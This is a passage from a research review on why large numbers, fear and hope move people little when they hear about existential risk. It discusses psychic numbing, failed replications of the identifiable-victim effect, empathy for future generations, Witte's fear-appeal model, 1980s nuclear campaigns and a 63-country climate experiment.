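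The evidence for flattening is stronger. In a third experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds gave a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Slovic points out that this works out to $1,111 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

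The evidence for a falling curve comes from small differences and small groups. The three-kronor gap in real donations is statistically significant only if the researchers assume beforehand that two children cannot attract more money than one. Without that assumption, p is about 0.10. Another experiment, with 107 students, found a slight but steady decline, from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. None of these experiments went beyond eight children, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to billions of lives.

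The flattening itself depends on how the numbers are presented. When researchers gave the same war casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose from 0.32 to 0.99, which is almost a straight line. Numbing was also less common when Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues put the medical treatments side by side and stated how many lives each would save.

Economists have disputed scope neglect for similar reasons. Exxon paid for the bird survey after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected lawsuits and stood to benefit from showing that such surveys cannot measure environmental damage. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Richard Carson accepts that surveys can produce scope neglect but denies that they generally do, citing more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different quantities. In two large in-person surveys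 with extensive visual aids, people were clearly willing to pay more for larger quantities. Scope neglect is therefore common when people answer quickly about something unfamiliar, but they can take quantity into account under other conditions.

### Why feeling does not keep up with numbers

One explanation is limited attention. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that people easily form a vivid impression of one child, and that a second child divides their attention and weakens the feeling. They recorded activity in the cheek muscle that students use to smile, as a sign of positive feeling. The activity was strongest for one child and much weaker for two or eight, and students with more activity tended to give more.

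If attention is the problem, presenting many people as a unit should help. The students in the table's last column pledged an average of 20.0 kronor to eight unrelated children. Other students saw the same eight children in one photograph, read that they were a family, and pledged an average of 32.1 kronor, about as much as students pledged to a single child (31.8). The 131 students were split among five versions, so each average comes from only about 26 people.

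This account also fits the bird survey. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the sums people name in such surveys express an attitude rather than a price. Someone who pictures one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers feels roughly the same whether the question mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Cameron and Payne (2011) proposed that many victims distress people more than one does, so people protect themselves by deliberately dampening their emotions and turning their attention away. Västfjäll and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results. Negative feelings tended to rise with the number of children, as Cameron and Payne would expect, but only positive feelings predicted how much people gave. But students in the real-donation experiment rated their feelings after giving, so the generous ones may have felt good because they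 had been generous, which leaves the question open.

Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga argued in 2015 that people may also feel discouraged by those they cannot help. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 solves 41% of the problem, while saving 4,500 out of 250,000 solves less than 2% and can feel too small to matter. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews several studies in which people became less willing to help the same number of victims as the total in need grew.

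This is a problem for the usual expected-value argument. An advocate who says that a project would save a hundred million lives in expectation, out of 10¹⁶, is describing a hundred-millionth of the lives at stake. The same project might sound better if the advocate described the share of the risk it removes. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% halves the danger, and preventing extinction saves everyone, so there are no unsaved people to feel discouraged about.

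Researchers writing for the British Academy instead explain numbing by how people compare death tolls. People judge a death toll against others they know of, and most disasters kill few people. A rise from 5 deaths to 50 makes a disaster deadlier than many more of the ones they know of, but a rise from 50,000 to 500,000 makes it deadlier than hardly any more. The researchers' model predicts that people in countries unused to mass deaths will find a medium-sized disaster especially shocking. It also implies that nobody has a useful comparison for the death of eight billion people, let alone the loss of 10¹⁶ lives.

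Officials may become numb as well. Slovic cites Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning in the 1960s. The expected death toll of the US plan for war with the Soviet bloc rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Ellsberg, it rose because hydrogen bombs had replaced atomic bombs on the same targets, and nobody had judged the increase necessary. Numbing would explain why so few planners objected, but so would bureaucratic habit.

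### One identified person

Charities have long assumed that a single person with a name and a face raises more money than a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. An often-cited case is Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned on the way to Greece in September 2015. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that after newspapers printed photographs of his body, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May received much less attention. But the photographs of Kurdi appeared all over the world, so donations may have risen because of the publicity rather than because there was a single victim.

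In the field experiments in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic taught people that donors favour identified victims over statistical ones. People who had learned this gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell. This suggests that careful reasoning about numbers may not make people more generous. Coleman and colleagues' training in expected value was similarly unsuccessful.

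Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the work of Small and colleagues and found no support for the underlying effect. According to the replication atlas run by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, identifying the victim explained practically none of the variation in people's responses (between 0% and 0.3%, with 95% confidence). The upper limit corresponds to an effect of about d = 0.11, half the size of the smallest clear effect that MacAskill's lecture had on beliefs.

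A second replication also failed. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* (Majumder and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, this time with 2,003 Americans. It found no difference between what people would contribute to one identified victim and to one unidentified victim.

These results were partly foreseeable, because a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had found that the average effect in earlier experiments was a correlation of only 0.05, or about d = 0.1. A later meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues did find that people tend to help less as the number of victims rises, but meta-analyses of published work can overstate an effect because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

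The two replications tested whether identifying a victim matters, not whether two victims attract less help than one, so they do not refute compassion fade. But they weaken the usual explanation for it, that one vivid individual arouses a feeling that a group cannot. And if 2,000 people are too few to show an identifiable-victim effect, the results from groups of 100 to 200 Swedish students need replication in larger samples before advocates base a campaign on them.

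### People who would never exist

The refugees and hungry children in these experiments exist and are suffering. If humanity died out, the people of the year 3000 would not suffer, because they would never be born. So it is not clear that results about victims apply to them.

Some of these explanations seem not to apply to people who would never be born. They would feel no pain, so nobody needs to damp their own distress at it. Results from the sterilisation version of Schubert and colleagues' study even suggested, at least in Britain, that thinking about victims can distract people from the lost future.

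Other explanations should apply more strongly to future people. Nobody can picture the face of a potential person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found that people were more willing to compensate others who had lost money when it was already settled who the losers were, even without any information about them. Nobody can settle who will live in a thousand years. The experiment has not yet had a large replication, and large replications of related findings have gone badly.

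In *Numbing Toward Future Generations*, Vicente and Rodríguez Nuesch (2024) apply the idea of numbing to people not yet born. They attribute this numbing to a preference for immediate rewards and the difficulty of feeling empathy across time. Both causes concern how far in the future people live, not how many there are, so a person could feel little for one sufferer in 2300 without psychic numbing in the usual sense.

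### Imagining Mary in 200 years

Matthew Coleman and the psychologist David DeSteno measured this effect of time in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*. In the first of four experiments, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging either now or 25 years from now. They expected her to feel much the same pain in both cases, but they were less distressed when the injury was in the future (d = 0.23). A second experiment, about a lung complaint, gave a similar result (d = 0.28).

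Participants in the second experiment also chose between treating three people now and treating 300 people in 50 years. On average they leaned towards treating the three, despite the hundredfold difference. This doesn't necessarily show indifference to the future, since they might reasonably have expected medicine to improve by then. Those who had read about a future Mary leaned less strongly towards the present and agreed more that future lives matter equally. Thinking about a future sufferer can therefore raise concern for future people in general, even though she arouses less distress than a present one.

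Coleman and DeSteno found that people pledged only slightly less to help future sufferers than present ones. They told 2,448 people that a real charity, the Clean Air Task Force, would relieve lung disease either today or 200 years from now, and asked how much of $20 they would donate. The average pledge was $10.50 for present sufferers and $9.89 for future ones, about 6% less. The researchers carried out only five participants' choices, so pledging the full $20 cost a participant about four cents on average.

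Coleman and DeSteno attribute the lower pledges to weaker empathy, but participants rated their empathy after deciding what to give, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match. More strikingly, the 200 years made little difference, and a gap of 6% is far too small to explain why Americans ranked extinction so low.

In *The empathy gap that is imperilling future generations*, Coleman suggests that the real gap is probably larger, because people usually talk about future generations as a group and find it easier to empathise with one person. The failed replications make this less certain than it once seemed.

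People feel less for future sufferers partly because they picture them less clearly. Law and Syropoulos (2025) cite research in which people imagine near futures more vividly and feel more connected to them than to distant ones. Uncertainty also makes the future harder to imagine (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024). To make the picture clearer, Coleman and DeSteno asked some of the 1,179 participants in their last experiment to spend 30 seconds imagining Mary falling ill 200 years from now in as much detail as possible, including her facial expression and the sounds she made.

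Participants who did the exercise felt about as much empathy for the future Mary as others felt for a present one. However, nobody did the exercise for a present Mary, and it might well have raised empathy for her too. The researchers also measured only empathy in this experiment, so it does not show that the exercise would lead anyone to do more for future people.

### Letters from 2050

A larger trial, reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), did measure action. It recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under and gave each parent two descriptions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters about the same two futures, written by AI in the voice of someone living in 2050. A third group read letters that seemed to come from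 their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

Both kinds of letter raised parents' empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Neither had a detectable effect on what parents supported or did. On a seven-point scale of support for a package of climate policies, the two groups scored 0.01 and 0.05 points below the parents who had read the report. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did was three to four percentage points higher among letter readers. That difference could easily be chance, but the results are also compatible with a rise of nine or ten points.

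Among parents, each extra point of empathy went with about half a point more support for the policies. If empathy caused that support, the stranger's letters should have raised support by about a third of a point, but they did not raise it at all. Either empathy and support merely tend to occur in the same people, or the letters had another effect that cancelled the gain.

Powdthavee and colleagues found what may be an instance of the second possibility. Parents who read letters felt better about the good future and worse about the bad one, but they also thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 points out of seven for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is tentative. If it holds, describing a wonderful future vividly can make people want it more but also make it seem less likely to them.

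The trial's analysis covers 1,654 parents and excludes another 768 who did not read both scenarios. Of those included, 659 had read the report, but only 515 and 480 were in the two letter groups, so more parents probably dropped out of those groups. The parents who finished the letters were presumably more interested, which makes the lack of any effect on policy support stronger evidence that the letters don't increase it. However, the comparison group read about the same two futures, so the trial tested only whether a personal story works better than a plain report, and the report may already do some good.

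Reading a letter may also have less effect than writing one. In a climate experiment in 63 countries, writing to a future generation was one of the more successful ways to raise support for climate policy. The parents in the letters trial only read letters, and many people distrust text they know an AI system wrote.

The people in these letters were also much easier to care about than Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people. They would be alive in 24 years, and one group of parents read a letter supposedly written by their own child. A story about strangers a million years from now would have to overcome far more distance to have the same effect on empathy. The parents who most supported climate policy were those who felt motivated to act and, to a lesser degree, those who felt afraid, but the letters increased neither feeling.

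## Fear, efficacy and overwhelm

Anyone who argues that extinction would destroy the future also has to describe extinction, which may frighten people who are unmoved by large numbers. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Health campaigners have long used fear appeals to persuade people to quit smoking or wear seat belts, and psychologists have argued for about seventy years about whether frightened people act or avoid thinking about the threat.

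### From threat to action or denial

In one of the earliest experiments, published in 1953, Janis and Feshbach tried to persuade school pupils to brush their teeth. A frightening lecture about oral cancer and similar dangers had less effect than a much milder one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the researchers identified three ways people defend themselves against an alarming message: they stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget the message and play down the danger. But reviews of later experiments found that more frightening messages generally worked better.

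The communication researcher Kim Witte set out to explain both results. She first presented her theory, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, then applied it to messages about environmental and technological risks. The model has three steps:

1. **Threat.** Listeners judge how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing.
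2. **Efficacy.** Listeners who feel threatened judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message leaves this out, they rely on experience and existing beliefs.
3. **Response.** If their sense of efficacy outweighs the threat, they act on the danger. If the threat outweighs it, they manage their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

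For example, someone who feels at risk of skin cancer will wear sunscreen if they trust it, but will try not to think about skin cancer if they believe it is too late.

The threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy, or how able they feel to cope, determines whether they act or avoid the problem. People who feel well able to cope become steadily more willing to act as the threat grows, while people who feel helpless reject the message from the start. For people in between, more fear makes them more willing to act until they reach what Witte calls the critical point, where the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up.

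A threat can also seem too weak to make people act. In 1988 the US authorities announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer. Testing was simple and cheap, but the public hardly responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average.

The critical point depends on how each person weighs threat against efficacy. Unless researchers measure both, they can explain almost any result afterwards by supposing that efficacy was higher or lower than it seemed. Witte's practical advice, that a message about a danger should also tell people what to do, is easier to test. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk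 of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

### When everything is at stake

Suppose an advocate tells an audience that a catastrophe could kill everyone and prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, but doesn't say how anyone could help avert it. In Witte's terms, mentioning the lost future makes an extremely severe threat even more severe but does not increase efficacy, the audience's sense that they can prevent the catastrophe. If the audience is already afraid and feels helpless, the model predicts that the argument from the size of the future will push them further towards denial.

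The usual expected-value calculation may make this worse. An advocate who says a project is worth funding even if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is also saying that the project will almost certainly make no difference.

Many listeners may not feel afraid at all. The median American in the survey by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction this century at only 5%, and the loss of future generations would not harm anyone in the audience personally. People who aren't afraid have no fear to deny, but they may still do nothing out of indifference. Indifference and denial are hard to tell apart because both lead to inaction, but they call for different remedies. Indifferent people need to hear that the danger is real and could affect them, while people in denial need something they can do about it.

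The model also fits political dangers less well than medical ones. Preventing a nuclear war, unlike putting on sunscreen, takes more than one person. Most Americans told Coleman and colleagues that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, but that doesn't mean they believed they could reduce it themselves. Witte also counts angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of managing fear, although a campaigner might see those protests as the right response to the danger.

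### What experiments on fear have found

*Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), the most comprehensive review of the experiments, covers 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study measured the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a fear appeal and of a comparison group. The average effect was d = 0.29, slightly larger than the effect of MacAskill's lecture on beliefs in two of its three tests.

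Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, and when they described the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience. They also worked better when they asked for a one-time action, such as medical screening, than when they asked for a repeated one, such as dieting (Tannenbaum, *Do Scare Tactics Work?*).

Witte's model implies that warning people of a threat can make them less likely to act if they don't believe they can do anything effective about it, but the review did not find this. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said of fear appeals in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

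The health psychologists Peters, Ruiter and Kok hold that threat without efficacy fails. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that they and other colleagues concluded in an article that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and that at least seven published comments followed. Both sides accept that efficacy matters, but they disagree about whether a threat alone does a little good or none, and about how often real campaigns give people the efficacy they need.

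Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. The average of 0.29 combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, which is not enough to show whether fear appeals change it. In that study, a flipchart about tetanus led to the same vaccine uptake with or without a fear appeal.

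Fear also does not determine what a person will do. Psychologists cited in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* point out that a frightened person might sell shares, check the weather forecast or run.

Fear appeals work less well for repeated effort, such as dieting, than for one-time actions, such as screening. Donating or signing a petition can be done once, but work on existential risk often requires sustained effort, such as a career in pandemic prevention or years of pressure on a government. The experiments on fear appeals also rarely involved people who were very frightened. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti made this point in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay, *Scared stiff* (1986), noting that it would be unethical to terrify volunteers. One review they cited found a correlation of only 0.36 between how frightening a message was and how much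 fear the audience felt. Fear appeals could therefore still backfire on terrified people, even though they did not backfire in these experiments.

### The nuclear campaigns of the 1980s

The campaigns against nuclear weapons in the 1980s are the closest historical test of frightening the public about an existential risk. The paediatrician Helen Caldicott revived an American doctors' group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, in 1978. She went from town to town describing what would happen if a nuclear warhead exploded there. Insiders called this speech the "bombing run", and thousands of activists traced their commitment to it.

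By 1984 the group's director, Jane Wales, thought the speech was no longer useful. A listener had interrupted it one evening to say that the audience already knew all that and to ask what they could do. Another campaigner worried that university courses about the effects of nuclear weapons made students feel more powerless and depressed.

Sandman and Valenti argued that most people had shut off their feelings about nuclear war because they could not live with constant fear. They called this psychic numbing, a term coined by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, and distinguished it from both indifference and open fear. Here the term means an escape from terror, not the numbing to large numbers that Slovic studies. Sandman and Valenti thought that another frightening speech would encourage activists and wake up indifferent people, but make numb people more numb.

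They called this a wager and had little direct evidence for it. Activists' praise for Caldicott's speech doesn't settle the matter, because those activists may never have been numb. Anyone the speech drove away would not have joined the movement or told the story.

Surveys from the time are more representative. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them American. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at about one in three. About 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Yet most Americans seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it.

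In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama that showed the aftermath of a nuclear war in detail. Researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast, some within minutes and others months later. People thought more about nuclear war and became more pessimistic about food, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country. They also reported more hopelessness and less desire to survive a nuclear war.

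But their views on arms control and defence spending did not change, nor did their belief that they could influence decisions about war and peace. The White House and Congress received no flood of letters. Some people called an antinuclear telephone number or contacted campaign groups, mainly to ask for information. Interest in the subject faded after several weeks.

The film's publicity probably caused much of these changes, since people who had not watched it also reported thinking more about nuclear war and feeling more hopeless. The lack of change in policy views is easy to explain, since most Americans already supported a freeze and the film did not discuss policy. Fiske notes that it also did not show viewers how political action might help. In Witte's terms, the broadcast presented a threat without efficacy. It got people's attention and led some to look for information, but it did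 not change their politics or turn them against disarmament.

Fiske found that people who took action differed from the rest mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and whether they believed they could do something about it. Survivalists, who prepared to live through a war, also believed they could do something, but they were thinking of a different danger.

| Group | Could people prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | Usual response |
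|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes, by acting together | No | Political campaigning |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Building shelters and storing food |
| Most Americans | Not through citizens' action | Probably not | None |

Activists sometimes reported more worry and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. This fits Witte's model, in which people can be very afraid and still act if they think their action will work. But the surveys do not show that this belief made people activists. Antinuclear activists were also more active in other political causes, and campaigning alongside others may have given them confidence.

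In *Scared stiff*, Sandman and Valenti thought that inactive people were hiding their fear even from themselves. Fiske thought that researchers who worried about nuclear war might wrongly assume that everyone else did too. People who rarely think about a danger and doubt that they can affect it may be behaving reasonably. Hidden fear is also hard to test for, because people who believe in it can treat an apparent lack of fear as evidence of it. Fiske's explanation fits the surveys with fewer assumptions, although a telephone survey might miss feelings that people avoid.

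Frightening speeches about bombs could do harm if Sandman and Valenti were right. If Fiske was right, they could help by bringing the subject to mind, but the effect would fade, and few people would act unless they also saw a way to make a difference.

### The 63-country climate experiment

A much larger experiment on climate change allows a direct comparison between a frightening message and an appeal to future generations. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act. The organisers chose these from 36 proposals by behavioural scientists, combining similar ones and selecting those with the best support. The researchers analysed results from 59,440 people in 63 countries. They excluded about 24,000 others who finished the study but failed attention checks or did not complete a practice task correctly.

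Participants received one of the 11 interventions at random or, in the control group, a short passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. In the gloomy intervention, they rated their emotions about climate change before and after reading about catastrophes that could happen within a young adult's lifetime and seeing pictures of the consequences. The text resembled the bleakest climate journalism.

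In the letter version, participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child as an adult with a family in about 2055. They then wrote this person a letter explaining what they had done and still wanted to do to leave a healthy planet. The instructions suggested writing 100 words or more. Unlike the gloomy message, the exercise drew attention to the writer's own actions.

The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief that climate change is a serious threat and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. They also said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. They could then search pages of 60 numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid to plant one tree for each page completed, up to eight. MacAskill's lecture had not made people work harder at a similar task.

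| Outcome | Gloomy message | Letter to a future generation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect | Small rise |
| Support for climate policies | No clear effect overall | Rise of 2.6%, the largest of the 11 interventions |
| Willingness to share information | Rise of 12.1%, the largest of the 11 | Smaller rise |
| Trees planted | Fall | Fall |

No intervention increased the number of trees. The largest rise in belief was 2.3%, from an exercise that made climate change feel closer by describing disasters in the participant's own region. Even the most successful interventions changed policy support only slightly. Belief had little room to rise, however, because the average was already about 86 out of 100.

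The effects also varied with people's initial belief in climate change. The gloomy message reduced policy support among people with low or moderate belief, while the letter raised support among almost everyone except the firmest sceptics. People who doubt a danger may take an alarming description of it as an attempt to manipulate them. Yet the gloomy message made even sceptics more willing to share information.

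The post that participants could share said that cutting out meat and dairy at two meals in three could reduce emissions from food by 60%, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. Fear may have worked so well for sharing because the post gave people who had just read an alarming text a simple action that they could pass on in seconds, and because bad news attracts attention online. The experiment did not test these explanations. Participants also only said they were willing to share, and the sharing result excludes about a third of the sample, who did not use social media.

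Policy support depends more on what people already value. A frightening description of floods gives people a reason to want something done but does not explain why a carbon tax would help. People writing the letter were asked to think about what they owed to a particular child, and writing down their good intentions may have made it harder for them to oppose policies that matched those intentions.

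The published study lists helplessness, which Witte's model predicts, as only one possible explanation for the fall in tree planting. Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), by two of the researchers, is less cautious. It calls gloom the worst approach for motivating action and says critics are right to fear that it demoralises people.

The length of the interventions explains the results better. Those that reduced tree planting took the longest, and people who have spent several minutes reading or writing may be less willing to search for numbers afterwards. The control group had to spend only ten seconds on Dickens. The letter and a friendly appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, though neither should have made people feel helpless. When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, five of the shorter or more neutral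 ones appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy message and the letter did not. That analysis was exploratory, and only a control task of equal length could separate the effect of fear from the effect of a long survey.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also considered whether supporting a policy or sharing a post made people feel they had done enough. In every group, people who did those things planted more trees. This counts somewhat against the idea, but people who care about the climate would do more of everything anyway.

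These interventions had limited success, but messages may still change behaviour. A later comparison of climate interventions, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found some that worked, although telling people their own carbon footprint did not.

The letter exercise, like the AI-written letters from 2050, concerned the next generation. It increased policy support, but this is only weak evidence that appeals based on 10¹⁶ people living over a billion years would work.

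### When fear overwhelms people

Fear is most likely to overwhelm people who believe in a danger, already feel very afraid and see nothing they can do about it. Researchers have studied these people least. Among the general public, a frightening message more often gets brief attention and little else. Advocates who worry about paralysing their audience may therefore be overlooking the more ordinary problem that people accept the warning but don't act on it.

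Giving people something to do helps with both problems. Fiske recommended actions that could work politically and that ordinary people could carry out. Sandman and Valenti suggested starting with something as small as a petition, because people are more willing to read a campaign's leaflets after signing. The campaign for a nuclear freeze gave people a clear demand and attracted millions of new activists in 1982. By 1985 many of them no longer believed it would succeed, and some had stopped campaigning.

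Advocates can't easily promise people, honestly, that their actions will reduce existential risk. Nobody knows how much citizens' campaigns reduce the chance of nuclear war, and one person's letter to a politician will almost certainly not decide whether humanity survives. An advocate who claims otherwise may win supporters and then lose them when nothing seems to change. Advocates can more honestly ask for help with a specific measure, such as a treaty or a pandemic warning system, and explain how many people it would take to get it adopted.

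## Hope and optimism

Advocates who argue from the size of the future usually describe how good it could be as well as how it might end. Many campaigners believe that this message gives people hope, and that hope motivates better than fear. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by hope, because people also use the word for optimism and for comforting beliefs that give no reason to act.

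### What hope is

Hope means wanting an uncertain good outcome and seeing a way towards it, while optimism means expecting a good outcome. Hope can exist only while the future is uncertain, according to *Neither hope nor fear*, an article on wildlife conservation. Campaigners who use the two words interchangeably make it hard to compare the messages they test.

The psychologist C. R. Snyder divided hope into a goal, routes to the goal, and a belief in one's ability to follow them. A campaigner who wants to prevent a pandemic caused by an engineered virus has hope in this sense if she knows of a possible route, such as a law that makes companies check orders for synthetic DNA, and believes her organisation can get the law passed. She can have this hope even if she thinks such a pandemic will probably happen anyway.

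Other people might feel just as good about the future without this kind of hope. Someone who expects any pandemic to be mild is an optimist. Someone who has heard that scientists have the problem under control feels reassured. Someone who can't bear the thought of a pandemic, and so believes none will come, is thinking wishfully. People can hold any of these beliefs without knowing what they could do. *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, a post on Mindwise, a psychology blog from Groningen, similarly objects that hope itself makes people feel better about something bad without solving the problem, and can lead them to see possibilities that don't exist.

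Psychologists disagree about Snyder's definition of hope. In *Hopium or empowering hope?*, a review of research on climate change, Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023) explain that some researchers follow Snyder and measure hope as a way of thinking, while others say that the motivating part of his definition belongs to efficacy. If efficacy is part of hope, a message that shows people what they can do is hopeful. If it is separate, the same message might work because of efficacy, and the hope people feel might be only a pleasant side effect.

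### Expecting catastrophe and working against it

A researcher who spends her career trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, but thinks there is a 70% chance of one this century, is a pessimist. She may still have hope in Snyder's sense. If she knows of a treaty that would lower the risk to 60%, and thinks she can help get countries to sign it, she has a goal, a route to it and a belief that she can follow that route, even though she would still expect a catastrophe if the treaty succeeded.

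A colleague with the same estimate might see no promising route and carry on without hope because he thinks it is his duty. Researchers interviewed dozens of people at a climate march. Some had no hope and had come out of duty. Others pointed to particular policies that made them hopeful. Still others had not felt hopeful until they arrived and saw how many people shared their concern.

People can act without hope. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023), a research review, reports that taking part in collective action can produce hope, so activists' hopefulness is weak evidence that hope led them to become activists.

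Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, surveyed 339 and then 313 adults in Germany. People who worried more about the environment did more to protect it. Hopelessness was not associated with what people did, but those who felt more hopeless reported lower well-being and life satisfaction. Hopelessness may still stop some people from acting. This would not show up in a survey that also included people who had become hopeless because they work on the problem every day.

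McQueen (2018) argues that campaigners should not replace fear with hope. She draws on Aristotle to describe a "civic fear" that leaves room for hope, strengthens people's sense that they can act, and gets them to deliberate about what to do. A researcher who expects a catastrophe and still works on a treaty seems to feel something like this civic fear.

### Are hopeful people more active?

Most research on hope and political action concerns climate change. One of the most detailed studies, published in 2019, analysed a survey of 1,310 Americans who accepted at least to some extent that global warming was happening. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) cites the study in arguing that some pessimists are highly motivated.

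The researchers distinguished constructive hope from false hope, and constructive doubt from fatalistic doubt. The table shows how strongly each attitude was linked to support for climate policies and to willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition. The figures are regression coefficients that control for the other three attitudes, and zero means no link.

| Attitude | Example of a statement people agreed with | Policy support | Political action |
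|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans cannot fight Mother Nature | −0.25 | −0.29 |

People who doubted that others would do enough were more willing to act. The link between constructive hope and political action was also stronger among people who had more of this doubt. False hope and fatalistic doubt often occurred together, which makes sense because both imply that human effort makes no difference.

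These are correlations, so they don't show that hope or doubt caused anyone to act. The study also measured constructive hope partly with statements such as "Humanity will rise to the occasion", which express an expectation. People who agree with that statement are optimists about humanity by the definitions above, but they may not know of anything they could do themselves.

In an earlier survey, the same researchers asked Americans to say in their own words what made them hopeful about global warming. The most common answer, from 17% of those who replied, was that they were not hopeful. The next most common answers were that people were making an effort (16%) and that awareness was rising (15%). Australians gave similar answers in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, where many drew hope from seeing other people start to care and change their habits.

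Geiger and colleagues combined the results of 46 studies from 38 articles. On average, people who reported more hope were slightly more engaged with climate change (a correlation of 0.18), meaning that they did more about it, intended to do more, or supported more policies. But the result depended heavily on what people were hopeful about:

- Hope about taking action, alone or with others, had a correlation of 0.40 with engagement.
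- Hope about climate change in general had a correlation of only 0.13.
- Hope that rested on denying the problem had a correlation of −0.40.

Hope about taking action comes closest to Snyder's account, because it involves something a person could do, but it is also the hardest to distinguish from efficacy. NAAEE, an association of environmental educators, summarises a survey in which students with more constructive hope also had more confidence in their own abilities. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed once researchers controlled for efficacy.

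### Messages designed to evoke hope

Experiments can show whether giving people hope changes what they do. The communication researcher A. E. Chadwick was among the first to design climate messages for this purpose, in a 2010 dissertation that also covered seasonal flu. In Chadwick's theory, people feel hope when they judge that an outcome:

1. fits their goals,
2. is important to them,
3. is possible but not certain, and
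4. would lead to a better future.

The argument from the size of the future could meet most of these conditions. It describes an enormously important outcome and a much better future, although it barely addresses whether that future is possible. But a message could meet all four conditions, and so evoke hope by Chadwick's account, without mentioning a way to reach that future, which is part of what Snyder thought hope required.

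Geiger and colleagues found 33 attempts to raise hope in 24 experimental studies. On average, they increased engagement only very slightly (d = 0.08).

| What people received | Attempts | Effect on engagement (d) |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth training or a computer simulation | 2 | 0.49 |
| A message about how they could contribute personally | 2 | 0.18, not significant |
| A message about why the problem matters | 6 | 0.12, not significant |
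| A message that society can deal with the problem | 12 | 0.05, not significant |
| A message that conditions could stay as they are | 3 | −0.19, not significant |

Eight more attempts combined several approaches and had no clear effect. The most common hopeful message, that society can solve the problem, hardly changed anything. People who argue for reducing existential risk offer much the same message when they say that humanity could survive and flourish.

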